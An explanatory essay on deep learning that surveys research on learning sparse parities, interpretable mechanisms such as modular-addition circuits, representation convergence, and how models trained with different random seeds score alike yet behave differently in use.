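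The examples contain enough information to identify the secret positions. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for secret positions and 0 for the others. If 010 gives "even", then s₂ = 0. If 110 gives "odd", then s₁ + s₂ is odd, so s₁ = 1. If 011 gives "odd", then s₃ = 1. This method, Gaussian elimination, usually needs only slightly more than 30 examples for 30 positions. Averaging the examples into one gradient loses nearly all of that information.

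### Slow progress on sparse parities

The task is easier when the parity is known to depend on only a few positions, because there are just 19,600 ways to choose 3 positions out of 50. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports that many kinds of network learn such sparse parities with ordinary SGD. Accuracy stays near 50% for a long time and then jumps to 100%.

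The evidence is against the idea that training succeeds by random search. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, yet none of a million training runs succeeded near the start. The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights and little on which examples SGD drew. Beyond a certain width, making the network wider also stopped reducing that time, whereas adding parallel guesses would keep shortening a random search.

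A model with a single ReLU unit shows where the progress comes from. It has five inputs, each +1 or −1, and all five weights start at 1. The correct answer is the product of the first two inputs, and the loss is minus that answer times the model's output. Averaged over all 32 input combinations, the gradient is −3/16 for the two relevant weights and +1/16 for the other three. Gradient descent therefore raises the relevant weights and lowers the rest, even though a single unit can't compute the answer.

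Barak and colleagues show that when k of the n positions are relevant, this difference shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples. Ignoring constant factors, for n = 31 that is about 30,000 examples when k = 4 and about 2 × 10²² when k = 16.

Some of the networks in these experiments had no spare weights, and random starting weights had almost no chance of being close to a solution. Gradient descent therefore finds solutions to sparse parity even though they are rare.

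### Supervising the intermediate steps

Training on the parts of a problem as well as the final answer can also strengthen the gradient. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a network several small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. When they trained the network on the final answer alone, it learned with one or two images but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 steps. When they also trained it on the slope of each line, it learned the task within 2,500 steps.

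Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove a similar result for secret parities. They split the parity of eight bits into four parities of two bits, then combine those into two results and finally into the answer. Thirty bits have only 435 pairs, compared with 2³⁰ subsets, so each early step has far fewer possible targets than the full problem. If the training data include the correct intermediate results, a one-layer transformer learns the task in a single gradient update.

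A fixed activation function made the model's job easier by turning the average of two bits into their parity, so the model only had to learn which bits to combine. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) supports the general point, because its bound on learning the parity of all the bits is much more favourable when the model writes out intermediate steps.

### Functions built to look random

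Gaussian elimination solves parity only when the labels are reliable. Each step adds equations, so their errors accumulate. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a sum of ten equations is wrong about 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Barak and colleagues note that researchers believe noisy sparse parities are hard for every method, not only gradient descent. Michael Alekhnovich stated this as a conjecture in 2003, and several cryptographic schemes rely on it.

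Cryptographers also design functions to be unlearnable. A pseudorandom function combines an input with a secret key of, say, 128 bits, and no practical test can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. A learner that predicted new outputs better than chance would be such a test, so if the function is secure, no practical learner can do this, whatever its architecture or optimiser. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, so their security is an assumption.

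These functions are simple in the sense that anyone with the key can compute them with a short program, and a network of moderate size could carry out the same steps. Suppose random weights give the right function with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Under the guarantee for guess and check, about 69,000 examples are then enough for 10% error, but the guarantee doesn't limit the number of draws, and the search would need something like 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A simple target is learnable in practice only if partial solutions are detectably better than chance. Photographs and text seem to meet this condition. For example, a network that recognises only fur and ears already beats chance at finding cats.

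### What transformers can express but don't learn

Questions that chain several facts together have a similar problem. Suppose a question says that John is a quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then asks what day John plays. The model must combine these facts with the stored fact that quarterbacks play football. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani et al., 2025) studies chains of k pairs of lookups, where each pair has one lookup in the question and one in stored knowledge. A transformer with log₂k + 1 layers, or four layers for eight pairs, can follow such a chain because each layer after the first can join two chains into one twice as long.

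They also prove that if every training example has the full length, any method that learns from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent usually does, needs a number of queries or examples that grows exponentially with k. Adding shorter chains to the training data removes this obstacle, whether the model sees them in order of difficulty or mixed together. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) cautions that hardness theorems of this kind usually show that some function in a class is hard, but that function may not be the one a developer cares about.

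Multiplication is one example. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers.

| Training method | Products entirely correct |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | about 1% |
| The same, with a 12-layer model | about 1% |
| Worked steps, gradually removed during training | 100% |
| An extra loss for predicting the running sum | 99% |

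By the end of training, the model in the third row received only the question and produced the answer directly, just like the model in the first row. A solution therefore exists in the two-layer architecture, but ordinary training did not find it. The failed model got about 81% of individual digits right. It learned the digits at both ends but never the four in the middle. The fourth digit from the right, for example, depends on ten products of single digits.

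Bai and colleagues conclude that the failed model is stuck in a local optimum, but a very weak signal would produce the same flat loss curve. They also cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion weights that reached 95%, so the failure isn't universal. How the problem is presented matters too. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) reports that 321 weights are enough when the digits are laid out in two dimensions and the network repeats a local operation, much as in long multiplication on paper.

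*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely has some long inputs where flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, because every flip changes the answer. The weights that compute parity at all lengths therefore occupy zero volume in parameter space, even in an idealised transformer that can represent it.

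Zero volume alone doesn't show that gradient descent can't reach such functions, though Kövér and colleagues call them "provably unlearnable". The solutions of the abx model form a curve with zero area, and gradient descent reaches it easily. The theorem also covers a function that just returns the first bit, which transformers learned reliably at moderate lengths in the same study. They failed on parity. According to *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026), the general question of which formal languages transformers can learn by gradient descent "remains wide open".

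### Can machine learning give exact answers?

In the interview that TWiT summarised, Wolfram said that machine learning is great for getting something "80% right" but usually the wrong tool for getting it "100% right". The multiplication model fits this description almost perfectly. Wolfram reasons that machine learning succeeds where many programs "do more or less the right thing", but an exact goal may require one particular irreducible computation.

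The mathematical results of 2026 are a harder test, because one wrong step invalidates a proof. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company wrote out its results in full in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Earlier in the year, people and AI systems working together had solved some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and written out the proofs in Lean, according to Lean's timeline.

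An unreliable generator can produce exact results if it has many attempts and an exact checker. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in 0.1% of its attempts. After 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is over 99%. Without a checker, that proof would be hard to find among thousands of wrong ones.

Checking each step helps even more. If a proof has 10,000 steps and the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, an attempt at the whole proof succeeds about once in 22,000 tries. If the checker rejects each wrong step immediately and the model tries again, the whole proof takes about 10,010 step attempts on average. Real proofs can take more, because a valid step doesn't always bring the proof closer to completion.

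A theorem can have many valid proofs, and a proof checker accepts any of them, whereas a multiplication problem has only one correct product. So a goal can be exact and still have many solutions, which Wolfram's contrast between roughly right and exactly right doesn't account for.

These proofs refute the claim that machine learning is unsuitable for exact work. The network itself can still make mistakes, and the guarantee comes from a conventional program whose rules people wrote. For example, according to Lean, in Tau Ceti, a project to build a library of formal mathematics, people set the direction, AI systems write and review the code, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs.

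Wolfram expects a layer of language models on top of a "computational bedrock" of exact methods. He describes the language layer mainly as an interface, but in these proofs the models also did much of the mathematics.

A checker helps little when the generator almost never produces a correct solution. Anyone can test a guessed 128-bit key against a few known outputs, but a random guess is right only once in about 3 × 10³⁸ tries, and a secure function's outputs don't show whether a guess is close.

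The checker also needs an exact statement of the goal. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gives one for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Lean can verify that a proof establishes such a statement, but people have to judge whether the statement means what they intended. Nobody has written an exact statement for most of what people ask of language models, such as a fair summary or good advice.

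## Do trained networks contain mechanisms that people can understand?

People can explain why a proof checker accepts a proof because they wrote its rules, but nobody wrote the rules that a trained network follows. If training keeps whatever happens to lower the loss, the shortest explanation of the network may be nearly as long as a list of all its steps.

Wolfram expects no "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does. He thinks an understandable system has to be computationally reducible, meaning that there is a shortcut for working out what it does, and that a network limited to reducible processes would probably lose much of its ability. But he says that even an irreducible system always contains some pockets of reducibility.

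The inference is incomplete, because training can produce an understandable mechanism without requiring one. This will happen if such mechanisms are common among the solutions, or if the search favours them. Wolfram's evidence is the unreadable grids of his minimal models, but other researchers have examined the inner workings of trained neural networks.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, the network had to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted these, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to get the other pairs right.

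The researchers worked out from the weights that the network adds angles. The same method works for the 12 numbers on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1:

1. Place each number on a circle, with 30° per unit. The number 10 is at 300°, so its cosine and sine are 0.5 and −0.87. The number 3 is at 90°, which gives 0 and 1.
2. Combine them with the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The results are 0.87 and 0.5, which is the point at 30°.
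3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its own point and this one. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network therefore uses five circles with different angles per unit and adds the scores. On the clock face, a second circle with 150° per unit raises the correct answer's total to 2, while no wrong answer gets more than 1.

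Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network, and found that the network depends almost entirely on the proposed mechanism. Replacing 433 of its 512 hidden units with simple formulas made of sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions in the hidden layer's activity that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

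However, the network didn't need this mechanism to reach low training loss, because it first did so by memorising the training pairs. The circles then developed gradually, and weight decay removed the memorised answers because the circles need smaller weights. Without weight decay or other regularisation, the networks never switched to the circles. Regularisation therefore favoured the understandable solution over others that also fitted the training data. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) studies an even simpler network, for which one can derive suitable weights by hand.

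### One task, several algorithms

Networks trained on the same task don't always use the same method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention used the method above, which the researchers call the Clock. Those with attention fixed at a constant value used a different method, which the researchers call the Pizza.

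The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the points for the two numbers. On the clock face, the midpoint for 10 and 3 lies at an angle of 15°. The numbers 5 and 8 also add to 1, and their midpoint lies at 195°, on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, much like finding which slice of a pizza it is in.

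This method fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network makes up for this by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. Zhong and colleagues found that it got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The Clock network got all of them right with three.

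Whether a network learns the Clock or the Pizza algorithm depends on its components. The Clock has to multiply coordinates, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute. Stronger attention led to more Clocks and wider layers to more Pizzas, and some networks seemed to mix the two. This fits the wall comparison, since the components affected the algorithm as the available stones affected the wall's design, but a person can understand both algorithms.

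Many of the networks used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% of the four-layer ones did. Zhong and colleagues left the other arrangements, such as lines and three-dimensional curves, for later study.

The Clock and the Pizza may be two versions of one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to find a number from its remainders. On the clock face, 7 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so it must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so it must also be 2, 6 or 10, and only 10 is on both lists.

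A prime number such as 59 doesn't divide into exact groups like these. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks use approximate groups instead. Each hidden unit is active only when the answer falls in a certain stretch of one of the circles, and stretches from several circles overlap only at the right answer. They found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. Their proofs assume that each unit's response is a wave of a single frequency, which their experiments support.

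Whether two networks have found the same solution therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. The details still matter for predicting failures, because only a network that uses the Pizza algorithm does poorly on pairs of numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

### Rules of thumb in language models

Modular addition is a favourable case because it has a short formula. In larger models, researchers have often found collections of narrow rules. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) discusses several examples, including a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The transformer keeps track of the board internally, but it uses rules for particular squares, where a person would use one rule for the whole board. One of its rules is that if a player has just moved to A4 and there are already pieces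 on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent.

When researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59, they found that it relied partly on a rule that a number around 40 plus a number around 50 is around 92. This estimate is too rough to give the exact answer, 95, so another part of the model has to compute the last digit.

Each of these rules is easy to state, so they are easier to understand than Wolfram's grids. But there is no general method that covers all the cases. Even an accurate list of thousands of overlapping rules might not help anyone predict what the model will do with an unusual input.

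Explanations of language models are also much less complete than the one for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use many more mechanisms for much harder tasks. Writing in 2026, Simon and colleagues describe this research as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. They say the field has split between researchers who want full explanations and others who mainly want to make targeted changes to a model.

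Some changes to large models have short descriptions. Gröger and colleagues kept only the part of a fine-tuning update that was the same for every input, and this preserved an average of 85% of the improvement on reasoning and knowledge tasks. The result doesn't explain how the original weights work.

### Do different models represent the world alike?

An explanation of one network is more useful if it also applies to others. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks get larger and better, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A representation here is the list of numbers a layer produces for an input.

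In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) re-examined evidence from Huh and colleagues, who had used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, Huh's team found the ten others that an image model represented most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to that image's caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten images. The overlap was larger for better language models.

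Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with larger collections. For one pair of models, the average overlap fell from 13.5% (between one and two neighbours out of ten) with 1,024 images to 0.8% with 15 million. That is still far above chance, which would give less than one in a million, but much less than a shared representation would produce.

The size of the collection matters because in a small one, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so both models pick it. With millions of images, the image model can pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Agreement between two models of the same type hardly fell as the collection grew. Agreement between image and language models also held steady when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten. The models therefore agree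 on broad categories but organise the details differently.

Some measures of similarity also rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wider layers raise the score for such representations. Deeper models also tend to score higher, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

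Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the pairing between the two sets of inputs and measuring the scores that chance alone would produce. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of inputs disappeared. The models still agreed on which inputs were neighbours, though not on how far apart they were. Koepke and colleagues reply that neighbours among about 1,000 images reveal only broad categories, so the two studies may have found the same thing. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

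Even coarse agreement between separately trained image and text models is evidence that the data determine part of what is inside a network. But similar representations don't imply similar mechanisms. For example, the Clock and Pizza algorithms both place numbers on circles but then perform different computations on them.

### The same picture from a tidy and an untidy network

Kumar and colleagues compared networks that produce the same outputs but work very differently inside. Each network draws one picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Every hidden unit also has a value at each pixel, so its activity can be drawn as an image too.

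The tidy networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from 15 at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm then altered the weights of the networks that generated them and added new units. One line of pictures led to a skull, though nobody had set a target. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using SGD, to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

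In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and later units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the SGD network, the hidden units show irregular patterns, and the two sides match only at the output. When the researchers varied one weight at a time, some weights in the Picbreeder network opened the mouth or closed an eye, while changing a weight in the SGD network distorted the whole skull.

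For a smaller example, suppose two networks both compute 3|x|. One calculates |x| and multiplies it by 3. The other uses one ReLU unit for positive x and another for negative x, each with an outgoing weight of 3. If we change one 3 to a 4, the first network computes 4|x|, which is still symmetric, while the second becomes steeper on one side only. Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if it stores one regularity in separate pieces, as the second network does, and entangled if the pieces also affect things that should be independent.

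The comparison proves that an architecture can contain both a tidy and an untidy solution and that SGD can end at the untidy one, but it is weaker evidence about networks in general. The SGD network trained on every pixel of a single picture, so there were no new inputs on which a general rule would have helped. The skull also isn't perfectly symmetric, so mirroring one half would not reproduce it exactly. The Picbreeder network descended from networks whose simpler, symmetric pictures people had selected. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls as a next step, since this might lead SGD to a network that uses one rule for both sides.

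Gradient descent may not be the main cause of the fracturing. In earlier work, when the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder had to reproduce particular pictures without human guidance, it produced larger networks than the originals. This suggests that aiming at a fixed target matters more than the search method. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's visitors with AI models. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the one from SGD, but its weights didn't neatly control features such as the eyes or mouth. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) finds that gradient descent can also reach tidy solutions, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns.

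Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have the same problem. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but it got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. It may have a single method for adding objects, or it may only have learned more separate cases, and the skulls show why we can't tell which from correct answers alone.

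### Will there be a scientific theory?

Simon and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to a theory of deep learning is complexity. Researchers already know the exact rule that updates the weights and can record every weight and gradient. One objection is that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that many of the phenomena are recent and that other sciences also took decades. They agree that a full account of large language models is a long way off, but point out that theories of smaller parts are already useful.

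In the last hidden layer of image classifiers, the examples of each class cluster tightly around their average by the end of training, and the class averages are equally far from one another. With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle. Theorists can derive this arrangement for networks trained on cross-entropy with a little weight decay. This regularity is precise, but it doesn't explain how the earlier layers tell a cat from a dog.

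For questions like that, Simon and colleagues turn to researchers who study the mechanisms inside trained networks. They compare this work to biology. Much of it rests on assumptions that nobody has proved in general: that concepts correspond to directions in a layer's activity, that each concept is active for only a few inputs, that mechanisms sit in identifiable parts of the network, and that complex mechanisms consist of simpler ones. Simon and colleagues list the question of when training produces these properties as an open problem. With a theory that answered it, researchers would also know where to expect Wolfram's pockets of reducibility.

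They also answer the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. In April 2026 they doubted that AI would solve the theory of deep learning without human experts, a prediction that looks less safe after the mathematical results of the following months. They also reply that people who oversee AI systems need a theory they can read themselves, and this still holds.

### How irregular are the stones?

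Wolfram's trade-off between understanding and power does not hold for modular addition, where the network performed better after Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the part they understood. That result doesn't show whether the trade-off holds for photographs or language, which may have no short formula.

For language models, "irregular stones" seems to describe how the parts fit together better than it describes the parts themselves. Researchers can identify many individual rules and concepts, and some of the coarse structure recurs across models because it comes from the data. But the models also contain overlapping rules that no designer would have chosen, and nobody knows what share of their behaviour could be explained in terms people understand. The tidiest mechanisms appeared where something besides the training loss favoured them, such as weight decay in the addition networks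 or human choices in Picbreeder. How understandable a network is may therefore depend partly on how people train it.

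## Why do models with equal scores behave differently in use?

When several solutions fit the training data, as many parabolas fit two points, which one training finds depends on the random starting weights, the order of the examples, the architecture and the optimiser. These solutions usually score about the same on ordinary test data, so their differences appear only when people use the network on other kinds of input.

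In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022, first released in 2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They argue that underspecification is a key reason why models often disappoint in use.

### Changing only the random seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. They checked that the resulting networks scored nearly equally on ordinary test data, then gave them stress tests, each targeting a particular requirement of real use.

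For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet. The stress tests included strongly distorted versions of the test photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test images | Average of the 50 copies | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Low contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
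| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |

The copies differed more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. With 50,000 test images, sampling error at that accuracy is only about 0.2 points, so the copies really did differ. A larger model pretrained on about 300 million images did much better, averaging 86.2% on ordinary images and 46.2% on low-contrast ones. But across 30 fine-tuning runs, the standard deviation of its accuracy was still 1.9 points on low-contrast images, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

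The medical tests used changes that could easily occur in a hospital. Classifiers of eye disease had similar scores on ordinary test images, but their scores varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The scores of skin condition classifiers varied more on some skin types than on the test set as a whole. Other models predicted kidney injury from hospital records. Shifting the times of day in those records changed some predictions, and the number that changed depended on the seed.

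For language, they pretrained BERT, a language model from 2018, five times and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times. The resulting models scored similarly on standard tests but relied on gender stereotypes to different degrees, for example when deciding which person a pronoun referred to. Some of this variation came from the pretraining seed, which a developer who only downloads and fine-tunes a model can't change.

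These copies all passed their held-out tests, so this isn't ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on held-out ones. D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between training and use, where the model that scores best in training is the wrong one for the job. In an underspecified problem, a model that works in both settings may score just as well on the held-out test, but nothing in the training procedure favors it.

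### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found an even wider spread. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, all from the same pretrained weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on crude rules. One such rule is that a sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. This works on most ordinary examples, but it fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The table shows percentage accuracy on four kinds of pair where this rule gives the wrong answer. Guessing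 would score 50%.

| Sentence pair | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Extra phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Two people joined by "and" | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive sentence turned into an active one | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Someone choosing between these copies by standard test score could hardly have told which kind they were getting. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many equally attractive local minima, so small random differences in training determine which one the network reaches. Later work supports this for the fine-tuned BERTs. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that used sentence structure and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. So low-loss paths connect some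 trained networks, but not every pair with equal scores.

In the row for passives, by contrast, all 100 copies failed, so their training data or a bias they all shared must have favoured the crude rule. A developer who compared copies with different seeds would have noticed the problem with swapped subjects, but not the one with passives.

### A chest drain instead of a collapsed lung

Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) is a standard overview, and *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) examines a case in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a drain. A network can lower its loss by recognising the drain. In experiments on two collections of X-rays, CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, performance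 fell when the researchers excluded images with drains.

Suppose a test set contains 100 patients with a collapsed lung, and 80 of them already have a drain. A network that recognises only drains finds 80 of the 100, which looks respectable, but it misses all 20 untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

Whether training with different seeds would reveal reliance on drains depends on the data. In a structural mismatch, drains predict the label better than anything else in the image, so reaching the lowest loss requires using them and every copy will probably do so. In underspecification, the lung and the drain are equally good cues, so some copies may use one and some the other. A real dataset can contain both problems.

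Language models also learn shortcuts. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. It replied that this was wrong, then gave 13 as the correct answer. The model evidently had the right sum, but something in the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user. The researchers could look for the causes of such mistakes in Tülu 3, an open model whose training data are public. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote computer code when a question used very formal words. One such word, "elucidate", appeared about 2,000 times in its post-training data, and 85% of those uses came from a single coding dataset.

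### When the choice of model decides a person's case

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman described the problem of equally good models and called it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Researchers now define a Rashomon set as all the models in a function class whose error is within a chosen margin ε of a reference model's. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that the right margin depends on the application.

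A large Rashomon set does no harm by itself. For example, reordering a network's units gives a huge number of equally good models that always make the same predictions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the number of near-optimal models from their disagreement about individual cases, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

Suppose two models approve or reject loans, and each is wrong on 10% of applicants. They agree on every applicant if they make the same mistakes, and disagree on 20% if their mistakes don't overlap. The BERT copies were between these extremes even on the standard test. Their scores differed by at most 1.2 points, but two copies agreed on an average of 93.1% of the 9,815 examples, so they disagreed on about 680.

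This can make the outcome arbitrary for the person concerned. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* (2026) points out that two people with identical data can get opposite classifications depending on which near-optimal model someone picked. A model's accuracy doesn't adequately explain a rejection to a loan applicant if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies the problem in predictions of whether people will reoffend, where the data are noisy and many models do equally well.

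*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites work by Watson-Daniels and colleagues, who found that predictions vary most near the decision boundary and that this variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

Having many good models can also be useful. The recidivism study describes methods that search a Rashomon set for a less discriminatory model. If one exists, an organisation can switch to it with little or no loss of accuracy, which weakens the defence that good predictions required the discrimination.

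### Does scale narrow the differences?

Average scores are fairly stable when developers pretrain a large language model again with a new seed. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion weights that differed only in their starting weights. On HellaSwag, a test of about 10,000 questions on completing descriptions of everyday events, the final scores had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, it was 1.75 points, which is only about three problems.

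More recent measurements suggest that some of the variation shrinks as models get larger. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the standard deviation of scores between training seeds was 0.41 to 0.56 points for models with 1.34 billion weights and 0.03 to 0.09 for models with 3.33 billion. However, the larger model's scores still had a standard deviation of 0.45 points when runs used different random selections of documents from one of the datasets. Each figure comes from only three runs, so the estimates are rough. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 for three training runs of a model with 3 billion weights, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points.

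Equal averages can hide different answers. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained ten copies of each of five small language models, with 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two outliers among the 50 runs. They measured agreement on individual questions with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

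The value of κ settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5% of them. They disagree on the other 37.5%, even though their scores are similar.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) studied the same family of models, comparing the next-token probabilities of copies with different random seeds throughout training. The copies first became more alike as they learned how common each word is, then diverged as they learned to use context, although each was still getting better at predicting text. Copies of the larger models later converged again, at least partly, while copies of the smallest ended about as different from each other as they had started. Copies agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the", and least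 on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Variation can be much larger when a model is just big enough to learn a task. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the copies split into one group that could add the 40-digit numbers and another that mostly couldn't. They also replaced parts of the last layers of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights with random weights, and trained each model 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, copies of the smaller model split into two groups, one of which failed to answer in the right format. Every copy of the larger model learned the format.

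Scale therefore seems to reduce the differences between models in abilities they have securely learned. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) fits this pattern: across three seeds, its models agreed closely on most points of grammar, and the larger disagreements were mostly on points where accuracy was low. If so, bigger models would be more consistent on tasks that smaller ones do poorly on, but would still differ on tasks at the edge of their own abilities. These comparisons stop at 7 billion weights, so they provide little evidence about the largest current models.

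Fine-tuning adds further variation, and larger models don't always vary less between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but most of that came from which examples happened to be in the test set. The estimated standard deviation on unlimited test data was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one, so only the larger model's runs differed much in quality. Choosing the best-scoring seed would therefore have helped with the larger model but hardly at all with the smaller one.

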